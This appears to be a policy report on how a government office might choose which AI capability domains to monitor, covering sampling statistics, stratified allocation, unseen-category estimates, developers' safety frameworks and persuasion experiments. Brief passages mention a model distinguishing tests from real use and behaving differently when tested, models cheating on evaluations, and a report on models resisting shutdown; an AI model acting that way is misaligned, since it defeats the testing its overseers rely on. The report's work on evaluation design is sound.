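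An index can also give a rough warning when AI progress as a whole speeds up. In simulations by Ho and colleagues, their method usually detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months when all models sped up. It also raised false alarms in 38% of simulations with no speedup, so the office would have to check each alarm against other evidence.

However, ranking and monitoring require different tests. Maimon and colleagues picked the 12 tasks that the known factors explain best, which are the ones whose results the office could most easily have guessed. To catch an advance in one domain, the office should keep some tests with low loadings, after running them twice to make sure that the low loadings don't just come from noisy scoring.

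The most useful test the office could add would be one for persuasion. If it gave the test to 30 models of similar age, a correlation of 0.8 between their persuasion and general scores would have a 95% interval of about 0.6 to 0.9, and a correlation of 0.2 would have an interval of about −0.2 to 0.5. Thirty models would be enough to distinguish a domain that closely follows the general factor from one that mostly doesn't, at least until developers change what they train for.

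## How many domains to watch

Every new test, such as one for persuasion, takes money and staff time, so the office needs to know what it gains by watching one more domain. Suppose it has replaced its five overlapping domains with a list of 20 narrower ones and can afford to watch eight. These figures and any others below without a named source are illustrative.

### The chance of missing the fastest domain

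Call the number of domains on the list N and the number watched m. In any year, one of the N domains grows fastest. If the office draws its m domains at random, every domain has the same chance of being drawn, m ÷ N, and that includes the fastest. So the chance that the fastest domain is unwatched is

P(miss) = 1 − m/N

With 20 domains and eight watched, it is 60%.

The formula assumes that the fastest domain is on the list and that every watched domain has an indicator that can show its growth. If each indicator has an 80% chance of working, the office misses the fastest domain 68% of the time (1 − 0.8 × 8/20).

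It also requires either that the domains be drawn at random or that every domain be equally likely to be the fastest. The office can't count on either, because it picks domains that are easy to test. If each of its eight domains is twice as likely to be the fastest as each of the other 12, the chance of a miss falls to 43% (12 ÷ 28). If each is half as likely, the chance rises to 75% (12 ÷ 16).

The formula doesn't give a good place to stop, because each added domain lowers the chance of a miss by the same 5 percentage points. The office would have to watch 18 of the 20 domains to get that chance down to 10%. An easier goal is to watch at least one of the three fastest domains. If the office watches eight domains, the chance that it misses all three is 12/20 × 11/19 × 10/18, or 19%. If it watches 12, the chance falls to 5%.

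Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, matched the tasks in 43 benchmarks for AI agents to 23 job families from O\*NET. Together, the benchmarks covered 13 of the families, or 56.5%. If every family were equally likely to be the fastest to improve, an office that ran all 43 benchmarks would still miss the fastest one about 43% of the time. The true figure would be higher, because a single task can be enough for a family to count as covered. Benchmarks with more tasks don't necessarily cover more families. SWE-bench, with 2,294 programming tasks, covered 13% of them, while GDPval, with 220 tasks from many professions, covered 47.8%.

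### What correlation changes

So far the calculation has ignored the tendency of domains to improve together. The simplest way to include it is to assume that the growth rates of any two domains have the same correlation, ρ. *Maximum of sparsely equicorrelated Gaussian fields and applications* (2026) uses the standard construction for such variables, which splits each one into two parts:

growth = √ρ × shared part + √(1 − ρ) × own part

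The shared part is the same for every domain, and each domain's own part is independent of the others. All the parts follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Growth is therefore measured in standard deviations above or below what the office expected.

The shared part raises or lowers all 20 domains by the same amount, so it can't affect which of them is fastest. The chance of a miss therefore stays at 60% unless ρ is exactly 1, in which case all the domains tie.

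Correlation does change how far ahead the missed domain is likely to be. The office's natural guess for an unwatched domain is the average of the watched ones. If the 12 unwatched domains are independent, the fastest of them will on average exceed that guess by 1.63 standard deviations, the expected maximum of 12 independent draws from a normal distribution. If they are correlated, only the part of each domain's progress that the others don't share can put it ahead, so the lead shrinks to √(1 − ρ) × 1.63 standard deviations. Owen and Steck (1962), in *Moments of Order Statistics from the Equicorrelated Multivariate Normal Distribution*, showed how to extend other results from the independent case to the correlated one.

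| Correlation of growth | Chance of a miss | Average lead of the fastest unwatched domain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 1.63 standard deviations |
| 0.5 | 60% | 1.15 |
| 0.68 | 60% | 0.92 |
| 0.79 | 60% | 0.75 |

If one standard deviation is one doubling a year, a domain with a lead of 1.63 standard deviations will be 3.1 times further along after a year than the office would guess. A domain with a lead of 0.75 will be 1.7 times further along.

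Using 0.79 for growth is an assumption. Both 0.79 and 0.68 are Epoch AI's median correlations between benchmark scores, and growth may be much less correlated. The medians are also rough estimates of how scores correlate, since Epoch required only five models in common for each pair of benchmarks.

The office also has to be careful about which standard deviation it uses. The one in the table describes how uncertain a domain's growth is before anyone knows how fast AI as a whole will advance that year. If the office instead measures how much domains differed from each other within one year, the variation they share has already canceled out, so it should multiply that smaller figure by 1.63 with no further reduction for correlation.

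Assuming that growth is normally distributed makes extreme growth very rare, which may underestimate how often it happens, given the jumps of 2026. If each of the 12 unwatched domains independently had a 5% chance of a large jump every year, at least one would jump in 46% of years.

Because progress is correlated across domains, fewer need to be watched to estimate the general pace of AI progress. At a correlation of 0.79, using one watched domain to predict an unwatched one gives a typical error of 0.61 standard deviations. The error is 0.52 with three watched domains and 0.49 with eight. It can't fall below 0.46, because some of the unwatched domain's progress is specific to it and can't be predicted from other domains. Three domains therefore show the general pace almost as well as eight, and the main reason to watch more is to track progress in those particular domains.

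### One domain from each group

Equal correlation is a simplification, since some domains probably move together much more closely than others. The office can use these differences to sort its list into strata, which are groups of domains it expects to move together.

The method goes back to a dispute over how to sample a census. The Italian statisticians Gini and Galvani had to keep a sample of the 1921 census because the original sheets were about to be destroyed. They deliberately chose 29 of Italy's 214 districts so that the sample's averages matched the country's on a few known quantities, such as the birth rate. In *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method*, Neyman (1934) objected that such a sample represents other quantities reliably only if they have a straight-line relationship with the known ones. When he plotted average income against the birth rate for the Italian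 districts, the line was far from straight. An office that chose domains because their average followed a general AI index would take the same risk.

Neyman preferred stratified sampling, which means dividing the population into strata and drawing at random within each. Suppose the office sorts its 20 domains into five strata of four and watches one random domain from each. It will still miss the fastest domain 75% of the time, the same rate as if it had drawn five of the 20 without strata.

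Sampling from each stratum ensures that none goes unwatched. Five domains drawn at random from the whole list would cover every stratum only 7% of the time and would miss 1.4 strata on average.

Suppose the average domain doubles three times a year, while the four domains in the fastest stratum double 5.4, 5.1, 4.9 and 4.6 times. An office that watches only the third of these and assumes the others are similar will underestimate the fastest by half a doubling a year, a factor of 1.4. If it watches none of the four, it will have to use the general average of three and will underestimate the fastest by 2.4 doublings a year, a factor of 5.3.

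### When the strata are wrong

This protection depends on sorting the domains correctly. Suppose four domains move together and are all growing very fast, but the office doesn't know this and splits them across strata. It still has five strata of four domains each and draws one domain from each stratum.

| Where the office filed the four fast domains | Chance that it watches none of them |
|---|---|
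| All in one stratum | 0% |
| Three in one stratum, one in another | 19% |
| Two in each of two strata | 25% |
| No strata, five domains drawn from the whole list | 28% |
| One in each of four strata | 32% |

Putting one fast domain in the wrong stratum removes two-thirds of the protection. Spreading the four fast domains across different strata is slightly worse than using no strata.

A badly chosen stratum also leads to wrong guesses about the domains in it. An office might group self-driving with computer use because in both a system acts on what it sees. But self-driving improved far more slowly in METR's 2025 comparison, so an office that sampled it to represent the group would wrongly conclude that computer use was improving slowly too.

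Similar subject matter and correlated scores are therefore weak reasons for putting two domains in one stratum. Past growth rates would be the best evidence, but the office has none for domains it has never tested. It could start with provisional strata and test two domains in each for a year. If the two grew at very different rates, the office would know to split the stratum.

### Dividing the budget between strata

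Neyman also worked out how many units to draw from each stratum. His predecessor A. L. Bowley had recommended numbers proportional to the sizes of the strata. Neyman showed that, when the aim is to estimate an average or a total, a stratum should also get more of the sample if its members differ more from one another:

n_h = n × (N_h × S_h) ÷ Σ(N_k × S_k)

In this rule, known as Neyman allocation, n is the total number of units to draw, n_h the number from stratum h, N_h the size of that stratum and S_h the standard deviation within it. The sum runs over all the strata. If four domains always grow at the same rate, watching one is as good as watching all four, so the money is better spent where growth rates vary. When some tests cost more than others, *Neyman allocation*, a definition from Poland's statistical office (GUS), also divides each stratum's share by the square root of the cost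 per unit. A stratum of robot tests that cost four times as much as the others would get half as many tests as another stratum with the same size and standard deviation.

Suppose the office can watch eight domains, and growth varies most in stratum A.

| Stratum (four domains each) | Standard deviation, doublings a year | Formula | Rounded | Best whole numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 3.56 | 4 | 3 |
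| B | 1.0 | 1.78 | 2 | 2 |
| C, D and E, each | 0.5 | 0.89 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | 8 | 9 | 8 |

Rounding gives nine domains, one more than the office can monitor. Wright (2017), in *Exact optimal sample allocation*, notes that rounding also doesn't guarantee the smallest error, and gives a method that does. According to *Neyman Allocation, only exact* (2020), this method is mathematically the same as the one used to distribute seats in the US House of Representatives among the states. Every stratum first gets one place. Each further place goes to the stratum with the highest value of N_h × S_h ÷ √(k(k + 1)), where k is the number of places the stratum already has. In the example, A gets the first two extra places and B gets the third.

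With this allocation, the office's estimate of average growth has a standard error of 0.21 doublings a year. If it had given two places each to A, B and C and one each to D and E, the error would have been 0.26. But the office has to know the standard deviations to choose the better allocation. If it wrongly believed that C varied most and A as little as D and E, it would give C three places and A one, and the error would be 0.38. Neyman warned that a wrong adjustment can do worse than a proportional sample, and advised proportional sampling when nobody knows in advance which quantities the sample will have to estimate.

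Neyman allocation is also the wrong rule for an office that mainly wants to catch the fastest domain. Suppose the office thinks there is a 60% chance that the fastest domain is in A and a 10% chance for each of the other strata. Each domain it watches in A lowers the chance of a miss by 15 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for a domain anywhere else. With the allocation in the table, the office would miss the fastest domain 42.5% of the time. If it watched all four domains in A and one in each of the other strata, it would miss only 30% of the time. An office that cared more about dangerous domains could weight these probabilities by harm.

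### Checking the other domains in turn

The office can still cover its 12 unwatched domains with a rotating panel, checking a few at a time and starting again once it has checked them all. At two domains a quarter, a full cycle takes six quarters.

A domain that starts to grow quickly just after its check could therefore go unnoticed for up to 18 months. If it doubles every four months, that is 4.5 doublings, or about a 23-fold advance. The average wait is nine months, long enough for nearly a fivefold advance. Still, the panel lowers the chance that the fastest domain goes unexamined from 60% at the start to 50% after one quarter, 30% after three and zero after six.

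Four months is roughly the 131-day doubling time that METR measured for software tasks since 2023. The same data give 89 days if the trend starts in 2024, and METR's longer series, from 2019, gives 196 days. Over 18 months, the advance would be more than 70-fold with an 89-day doubling time and about 7-fold with a 196-day one.

The office could shorten the longest gap between tests at no extra running cost. Testing eight permanent domains every quarter and two others in rotation takes ten tests a quarter, which is enough to test all 20 domains every six months instead. The longest gap would then be 1.5 doublings, or a 2.8-fold advance, but the office would test the eight permanent domains every six months rather than every three. A permanent place makes most sense for a domain where capability grows unusually fast or where results give early warning about other domains, as a sentinel site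 does in disease surveillance.

Staff time may limit the number of domains before money does. METR says one time horizon evaluation takes at least one to two weeks. Its roughly 1,000 runs could in theory finish in a day, but tasks and software break, and people have to check whether the model cheated. A team doing one evaluation at a time would need 10 to 20 weeks to do ten, and a quarter has only 13 weeks. Rotating domains doesn't reduce the work of building tests, since a domain checked every 18 months needs as complete a test as one checked every quarter.

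Testing only the best model shows how good it is but not how fast models in the domain are improving. The office can learn both at once by also running the new test on older models. It shouldn't wait too long. When METR moved to its new set of tasks in January, it re-measured only 14 of 33 models, partly because some were no longer publicly available.

### Domains missing from the list

All these calculations start from a list of 20 domains. If the fastest domain isn't on the list, the office will miss it no matter how many of the listed domains it watches.

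The office can use Turing's estimator to estimate how much activity its list leaves out. Alan Turing developed the method while working on the German Enigma code, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025) discusses why it works.

To use this Good-Turing estimate, the office collects a random sample of tasks, for example from the requests that people send to AI systems, and sorts them into narrow categories. It then counts the categories that contain exactly one task. If n is the sample size and f₁ the number of these categories, then

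share of tasks in unseen categories ≈ f₁ ÷ n

If 300 of 10,000 sampled tasks fall in categories seen once, about 3% of all tasks belong to categories that the sample missed completely.

One way to see why is to check, for each sampled task, whether its category also appears among the other 9,999. It does for all but the 300 tasks that are alone in their categories. Those 300 are 3% of the sample, so the next task should also come from a category not yet seen about 3% of the time.

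*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a guarantee for the size of the error. With 95% confidence, it is at most

1/n + 2.42 × √(ln 80 ÷ n)

For 10,000 tasks, the formula gives a margin of error of 5.1 percentage points, which guarantees only that the unseen share is below about 8%. The formula covers the worst case, and the usual error is much smaller. If 100 categories appear exactly twice, for example, a 95% interval would be roughly 3% plus or minus half a percentage point.

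Both the estimate and the guarantee require independent draws from one unchanging distribution. If one company sent 500 nearly identical requests, the sample would contain far less information than an independent sample of the same size.

The result also depends on how finely the office sorts the tasks. With only its original five domains, no category would contain exactly one task, and the estimate would be zero only because every task had to go into one of the five. In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) adapt the method to find gaps in the data behind machine learning systems, measuring how much of a system's expected use falls in categories with fewer than a chosen number of examples. They sort recordings from wearable sensors into 14 activities, then into 78 categories that also account for the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement. The measured gaps grew with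 each refinement. In a still finer version, about 95% of expected use fell in categories with fewer than five examples. A minimum above one would suit the office too, because one sampled task shows that a domain exists but isn't enough to build a test.

An unseen share of 3% could be one common category or hundreds of rare ones. To predict how many new categories a larger sample would reveal, statisticians use a related formula, the Good-Toulmin estimator:

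new categories = f₁t − f₂t² + f₃t³ − …

Here t is the size of the additional sample divided by the size of the first, and f₂ and f₃ are the numbers of categories seen twice and three times. With f₁ = 300, f₂ = 100, f₃ = 40 and smaller numbers after that, another 5,000 tasks would reveal about 130 new categories. *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (2026) proves that, when t is no more than 1, no method can improve on this one by more than a factor of two. When t is greater than 1, its powers grow and the estimate can become very unstable. Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu (2015), in *Estimating the number of unseen species*, found estimators that work for larger t, but only up to a limit proportional to the logarithm of the sample size. Squaring the number of sampled tasks therefore only doubles that limit. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025), which estimates how many theorems language models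 could produce but haven't, also uses a smoothed estimator because the basic one varies so much between samples.

None of these methods can detect tasks that nobody yet attempts. Such tasks aren't counted in the estimated 3%, and a larger sample wouldn't contain them. People may start attempting a task only once AI makes it practical, and by then the distribution of tasks has changed. The estimate also measures how common tasks are rather than how important they are. An ability such as code-breaking could matter enormously even if it accounted for only one request in ten million.

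The office can at least notice afterwards that people have begun to do new things. If the mix of tasks stays the same, about 300 tasks in a second sample of 10,000 taken a year later should fall in categories absent from the first. If 600 do, the mix has changed, and the office should read those 600 before deciding which domains to add.

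## Choosing domains by threat or by breadth

Because a rarely used ability such as code-breaking can matter so much, many observers start from the harms they fear and watch only the abilities that could cause them. The alternative is to spread tests over many domains, including those that no one has linked to a harm.

### From a harm to an alarm

Selection by threat begins with a threat model, an account of how a capability could lead to a specific harm. The office names the harm, traces the steps that lead to it and identifies the capability that is currently the bottleneck. It then designs a test of that capability and decides in advance which result should trigger an alarm.

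Persuasion, which the office still doesn't track, is an example. Suppose the office fears that a foreign government will change the result of a referendum that one side would otherwise win by 50,000 votes. Just over 25,000 voters would have to change sides. If the government works through private conversations and one in 50 changes a vote, it needs about 1.25 million conversations. At 20 conversations a day, that is a year's work for 250 canvassers. Hiring so many people in secret is hard, so the supply of canvassers limits this method.

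An AI system that persuades as well as an ordinary canvasser would remove that limit. To test for this, the office could randomly assign volunteers to talk to a canvasser or to the model, and set its threshold at the point where the model changes as many minds as the canvasser. Tracing the pathway also shows that the next limit would be getting 1.25 million people to talk to a chatbot. A test of persuasiveness wouldn't detect when that became easy.

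Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also works backward from harm. The company identifies the main foreseeable paths to severe harm, then sets a "critical capability level" at the smallest set of capabilities a model would need to follow one of those paths. It adds "alert thresholds", which should flag a model that might reach the critical level before the next full assessment.

The office can work out how early such an alert has to come:

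alert level = critical level × 2^(−time between tests ÷ doubling time)

If a capability doubles every four months and the office tests it every six months, the alert threshold has to be set at 35% of the dangerous level. If the capability doubles every 20 months, a threshold of 81% would be low enough.

### What the developers track

The best-known lists of domains chosen by threat are the big developers' safety frameworks, which cover only very large harms. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts a harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or causes economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers catastrophic risks, such as threats to human existence.

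The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show they comply with the EU's AI Act, lists four risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's public account of how it follows the code, covers the same four. Another developer's framework from November 2025, archived by METR (2025), also covers them and adds a step for identifying other risks.

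| List | Domains | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Removed in this version |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN); cyber; harmful manipulation; AI research and misalignment | Exploratory level |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Known chemical and biological weapons; new ones; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Appears under misaligned AI |
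| EU code | CBRN; cyber offence; loss of control; harmful manipulation | One of the four risks |

OpenAI gives the most explicit rules for inclusion. It monitors a capability only if there is a plausible causal pathway to harm, a threat model in which the harm is severe, and a test that closely tracks the potential for that harm. The harm must also be new, meaning that nobody could have caused it at the same scale or cost with the tools of 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. If a capability fails some of these criteria, OpenAI can put it in a "research category", for which it develops threat models and tests.

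Requiring a test for each domain can exclude a very dangerous one. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological capabilities to its research categories in 2025, partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. A government office may have the classified access that OpenAI lacks, so it shouldn't simply copy OpenAI's list.

Anthropic's entry for automated research has a similar gap. The policy addresses any field where fast progress could threaten international security, such as energy, robotics, weapons development and AI, but for now the company tests only AI research. It expects AI to be strong in that field, finds it easier to assess, and argues that faster AI research could quickly bring on all the other threats. That last reason makes AI research an early warning for the other threats, but the warning would fail if robotics or energy research sped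 up first.

Even when two lists include the same domain, they can set different thresholds for it. One of OpenAI's tests for its top level of AI self-improvement is whether AI produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustains that speed for several months. Anthropic's equivalent is a doubling in the pace of AI progress that plausibly comes from automation. Measured against the same baseline, a tripling would meet Anthropic's threshold but not this OpenAI test.

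OpenAI's list may soon change. On August 18, the company announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework to reflect more capable models. Most of the framework dates back to 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

### Persuasion, dropped by one company and added by another

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion, but the version of April 15, 2025 removed it. OpenAI explained that the framework covered risks that meet its definition of severe harm, and that persuasion didn't fit the criteria. It also thought that many of the problems needed "solutions at a systemic or societal level". It said it would address persuasion in other ways, such as banning the use of its products for political campaigning and investigating influence operations. OpenAI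 didn't say which criterion persuasion failed, but the requirement that harm be immediate or irremediable looks like the hardest to meet, since influence campaigns usually take time and opponents can answer them.

Google DeepMind took the opposite approach five months later. On September 22, 2025, Flynn, King and Dragan announced a critical capability level for harmful manipulation in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (2025). It applies to models that someone could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations, in ways that could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm. They presented it as a way to apply the company's research on how AI manipulates people. A company representative said that a new set of tests included human participants, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025).

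The two companies seem to disagree more about what to do than about the facts. Google DeepMind also expects manipulation to cause harm more slowly than other threats and thinks society can defend itself. It treats these as reasons to avoid very costly security measures, while OpenAI treated similar considerations as reasons to stop tracking the domain. Google DeepMind still calls its level exploratory and says it may change substantially.

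OpenAI put manipulation back on one of its lists of risks on May 28, 2026, when it introduced its governance framework (OpenAI, 2026). The framework sets a much lower bar for harm, which includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three risks, but its work on manipulation is still at an early stage. It thinks monitoring after release may suit this risk better than testing models beforehand.

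Manipulation is therefore on the list without a clear way to measure it. Monitoring after release can catch influence campaigns, but a rise in the number caught could come from better models, more campaigns or better detection. The most skillful campaigns may also be the hardest to find.

OpenAI's point about society also applies differently to a government. A company has some reason to leave a problem out of a document about model releases if it can't solve that problem by changing its model. The office should watch risks that need a response from society, because it works for a government that can change election rules, fund media literacy or warn the public.

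### What persuasion experiments measure

Persuasion can be measured, but this requires human participants rather than a fixed list of answers. In March, Google DeepMind (2026) described an experimental design that separates efficacy, or how well a model manipulates people, from propensity, or how readily it tries. Researchers first record each participant's attitude, then randomly assign participants to a comparison group without AI, a model with no explicit instruction to manipulate, or a model explicitly instructed to do so. Afterwards, they measure attitudes again and check whether behavior also changed, since people can agree with a chatbot without acting on it.

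The largest experiments are in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, some of whom work at AISI. The team tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 participants in Britain. The most persuasive combination of model and instructions moved people's agreement by about 16 points on a 100-point scale. Extra training aimed at persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better prompts made them up to 27% more persuasive. Using ten times as much computing power in training added only about 1.6 points. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their statements less accurate.

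These results fit Epoch AI's "contingent" world, in which persuasion needs its own investment, and they strengthen the case for a separate persuasion indicator. The experiments don't show how much such a model would change an election, because the participants had agreed to take part, while real voters can stop engaging.

An indicator like this is expensive. The number of people needed in each group to detect a difference Δ between two models, with an 80% chance of success and the usual 5% false alarm rate, is

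n = 15.7 × σ² ÷ Δ²

where σ is the standard deviation of people's answers. If σ is 25 points, an invented but plausible figure, detecting a difference of 1.6 points takes about 3,800 people per model. Recording attitudes beforehand helps a great deal. If the earlier answers have a correlation of 0.8 with the later ones, they explain 64% of the variation, and the office needs only about 1,400. For a 5-point jump it would need about 140. The office could therefore afford to look for large advances every quarter even if it couldn't measure small ones.

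### Broader lists

Government-backed reports cover more domains than the developers do. The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, written by more than 100 experts for policymakers, covers general capabilities as well as risks. The risks include cyberattacks, weapons, and effects on jobs and on people's ability to think and decide for themselves. AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report, from December 2025, covers political persuasion and emotional reliance on AI as well as chemistry, biology, cyber and autonomy.

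Both are broad mainly in the harms they cover, and neither is close to a random sample of what AI can do. The international report also draws on others' published research, so it can mention a domain nobody has tested but has no measurements for it. Such reports help an office add domains to its list, but they are less useful for finding an advance that nobody expects.

### What each side gets right

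The main advantage of choosing domains by threat is that people already know what a warning means when they get it. OpenAI wrote its current definition of "Critical" cyber capability in April 2025. In August 2026, it applied its strictest security rules to work on Astra because the model might meet that definition. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model did meet it, which triggered a requirement for stronger safeguards. If the office had instead reported that AI had become very good at rebuilding old video games, a minister might have found that interesting but not known what to do about it.

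However, a threat list can include the right harm but miss a way of causing it. OpenAI's cyber thresholds concern attacks on well-defended systems and exploitable, previously unknown flaws. Someone who breaks an encryption method through mathematics could do similar damage, but a test of hacking skill might not show that this had become possible. Rules like OpenAI's also exclude harms that build up slowly and domains that are hard to test. An office whose job is to avoid surprises still needs to know about both.

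Threat lists can change. Google DeepMind keeps looking for further risk domains, and OpenAI has research categories for capabilities whose threat models are still being developed. But the search for new domains relies mostly on experts thinking of a pathway to harm. A broad set of tests can show that an ability has improved before anyone has thought of a use for it.

Monitoring broadly also has a serious drawback, because most advances aren't dangerous and each test in a harmless domain uses money that could have paid for a test in a dangerous one. The choice therefore depends on how much more the domains chosen by threat matter and how often capabilities in the others improve suddenly.

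### When the threat list wins

Suppose there are 12 domains and the office can watch six. Six of the 12 are listed threats, and a jump in any of them has a harm weight of 10. The other six are unlisted, with a harm weight of w, and each is k times as likely to jump as a listed one. If p is the chance that a listed domain jumps in a year, and every test works, the harm weight the office can expect to catch is

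six threats: 6 × p × 10 = 60p

six domains at random: 3 × p × 10 + 3 × kp × w = 30p + 3kwp

A random choice contains three listed and three unlisted domains on average. It does better than the threat list only if k × w exceeds 10, where k is how many times as likely an unlisted domain is to jump as a listed one, and w is the importance of a jump in an unlisted domain, on a scale where a jump in a listed domain counts as 10. For example, if unlisted domains are three times as likely to jump, a jump in one would have to matter more than a third as much as a jump in a listed domain.

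The same limit applies with 60 unlisted domains instead of six, because it depends only on the value of watching one domain of each kind. If k × w exceeds 10, watching six unlisted domains is better still, with a value of 6kwp. In this example, a random choice is never best for an office that knows both numbers.

The office doesn't know them. Of the three jumps of 2026 described earlier, only network attacks were clearly on the developers' lists. This might suggest k is above 1, but the three cases weren't a random sample. Developers also spend heavily on coding, which probably makes jumps in cyber capability more likely than jumps in most unlisted domains.

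The harm weight w is even harder to estimate, because nobody has written a threat model for an unlisted domain. Suppose k is 2, and the office thinks w has a 90% chance of being 1 and a 10% chance of being 50. The office's choice then depends on whether it uses the average of w or the most likely value. The average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 50 = 5.9, which makes k × w 11.8 and favors the random choice. With the most likely value, k × w is only 2, and the threat list is much better.

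The average is the right figure for an office that wants to catch as much harm as possible, but it depends almost entirely on the small chance that w is 50. If that chance were 5% instead of 10%, k × w would average 6.9 and the threat list would again be the better choice. The better choice changes at about 8%. Nobody can estimate the danger of a domain that has no threat model precisely enough to tell 5% from 10%, so it would be unwise to base the whole monitoring set on the average.

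### A threat core and a thin broad layer

The office can test some domains more thoroughly than others. Suppose a full test catches 90% of jumps, and a quick check costs a quarter as much and catches 50%. For the price of six full tests, the office can run full tests on four threats and quick checks on the other two threats and all six unlisted domains. The table compares this mixed design with the simpler ones, in multiples of p.

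| Design | k × w = 1 | k × w = 5 | k × w = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full tests of six threats | 54 | 54 | 54 |
| Full tests of six random domains | 30 | 41 | 68 |
| Full tests of six unlisted domains | 5 | 27 | 81 |
| Mixed design | 49 | 61 | 91 |

The mixed design is better than the threat list when k × w is above about 2.7, and only slightly worse below that. It also makes the choice depend much less on the uncertain probability that w is 50. When k is 2, the mixed design is better if that probability is above about 0.7%, so an office unsure whether it is 5% or 10% would prefer the mixed design to the threat list either way.

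Whether the mixed design beats the threat list depends on what share of jumps the quick checks catch. If they caught only 10%, k × w would have to exceed 27 for the mixed design to do better. At a k × w of 5, they need to catch at least 36%. The office can estimate this share by running quick checks on older models whose jumps it already knows about, in a few domains that also have full tests.

Dropping the full tests for two threats also raises the chance of missing a jump in each from 10% to 50%. A government may not accept that for something like biological weapons, regardless of the average. It could instead keep all six full tests and add six quick checks, which would raise the budget by a quarter.

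Some developers already combine the two kinds of test in a limited way. When Google DeepMind updates a model, it uses general benchmarks, among other things, to judge whether the model has changed enough to need new tests for specific threats. The office could use its broad layer to decide which domains to test for specific threats, as well as when. After a jump in an unlisted domain, staff would retest it, then spend a few weeks trying to trace pathways from the new ability to serious harm. If they found one, they would give the domain a full test and a threshold. If not, they would keep it in the broad layer and record the pathways they had considered, so that colleagues could reopen the question when an obstacle on one of them disappeared.

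The office could run quick checks on only six of the 60 unlisted domains at a time. It could draw them at random from each stratum and change them every quarter, covering the list in two and a half years. Random choice matters more in this layer than in the core. If staff picked the six that seemed most worrying, the broad layer would gradually become a second threat list and miss the same things as the first.

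## Tracking general abilities or subject areas

Most of the domains on the office's list are subjects or uses, such as chemistry, law or persuasion. The office could also track abilities that many subjects require, such as planning over several days, using software tools, learning during a task and correcting mistakes. An advance in one of these could improve AI's work in both chemistry and law, even if it knew no more about either.

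Another such ability is distinguishing a test from ordinary use. A model that can do this might behave differently when tested, which would make the office's results less reliable in every subject.

### How one ability can release many subjects

Suppose a model has four days to write a safety report on a chemical plant. It needs knowledge of chemistry, tools for searching the plant's records, and a plan it can keep to. If these three parts succeed independently with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, the model completes the report 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 16% of the time. Improving planning to 0.8 would raise that to 65%, while perfect knowledge of chemistry would raise it to only 18%.

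Better planning would also help with four-day jobs in other subjects. If the model's knowledge of a subject is good enough only 30% of the time, its success rate would still quadruple, but only from 5% to 22%. The largest gains would therefore come in subjects that AI already knows well. A chemistry exam that requires no planning wouldn't show the change.

The most useful abilities to watch are those that many tasks need and AI still lacks. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* asked workers to pick the five most important activities in their jobs and, for each one, to divide 100 points among the five abilities a robot helper would need most. In the 410 usable responses, planning, language, and three kinds of memory received the most weight in nearly every activity. Activities differed mainly in their secondary requirements, such as social understanding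 for work with other people. The AI systems in the study were strong in language and factual memory but weak in planning, so planning is a plausible bottleneck. However, the workers rated how important each ability was, not how much of it a task requires.

### When a strength can make up for a weakness

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in another. Psychologists call models with this assumption non-compensatory. *Misspecifying non-compensatory as compensatory IRT* (2025) explains that abilities add up in compensatory models, so a strong one can offset a weak one. For example, a person with a poor memory may manage well by planning carefully and taking notes.

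The workplace study uses a formula that covers the range between full offsetting and a strict bottleneck. Without a constant for overall difficulty, it is

z = −(1/τ) × ln[(1/K) × Σ e^(−τ × mₖ)]

K is the number of abilities the task requires, and mₖ is the margin by which the model's ability k exceeds the level the task requires. The chance of success is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)). When τ is close to 0, z is the average of the margins. As τ grows, z approaches the smallest margin, so the chance of success depends mainly on the ability with that margin.

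To apply this to the safety report, we can convert each probability p into a margin, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)). This gives 2.20 for 0.9, −1.39 for 0.2 and 1.39 for 0.8.

| Rule | Success with planning at 0.2 | Success with planning at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Full offsetting (τ near 0) | 73% | 87% |
| In between (τ = 1) | 42% | 86% |
| Weakest ability decides (very large τ) | 20% | 80% |
| Probabilities multiplied | 16% | 65% |

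The same advance in planning adds 14 points under full offsetting and 49 when the probabilities are multiplied. The researchers chose τ = 1 because it worked well in simulations, but they had used the same rule to generate the simulated answers. They left it to future work to determine which rule real tasks follow.

Some tasks do seem to have bottlenecks, while others let a strong skill make up for a weak one. *SkillEval* (Arda, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) estimated 100 skills for 3,811 language models from their answers to 9,523 questions. One question about people trading books required a model to follow both the order of events and who held which book. Models with both skills answered correctly 74% of the time, compared with 33% or 22% for models with only one, depending on which, and 10% for models with neither. On a writing task, by contrast, models skilled at keeping to a word count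 succeeded 97% of the time even if they lacked the other relevant skill. These two examples can't show which kind of task is more common.

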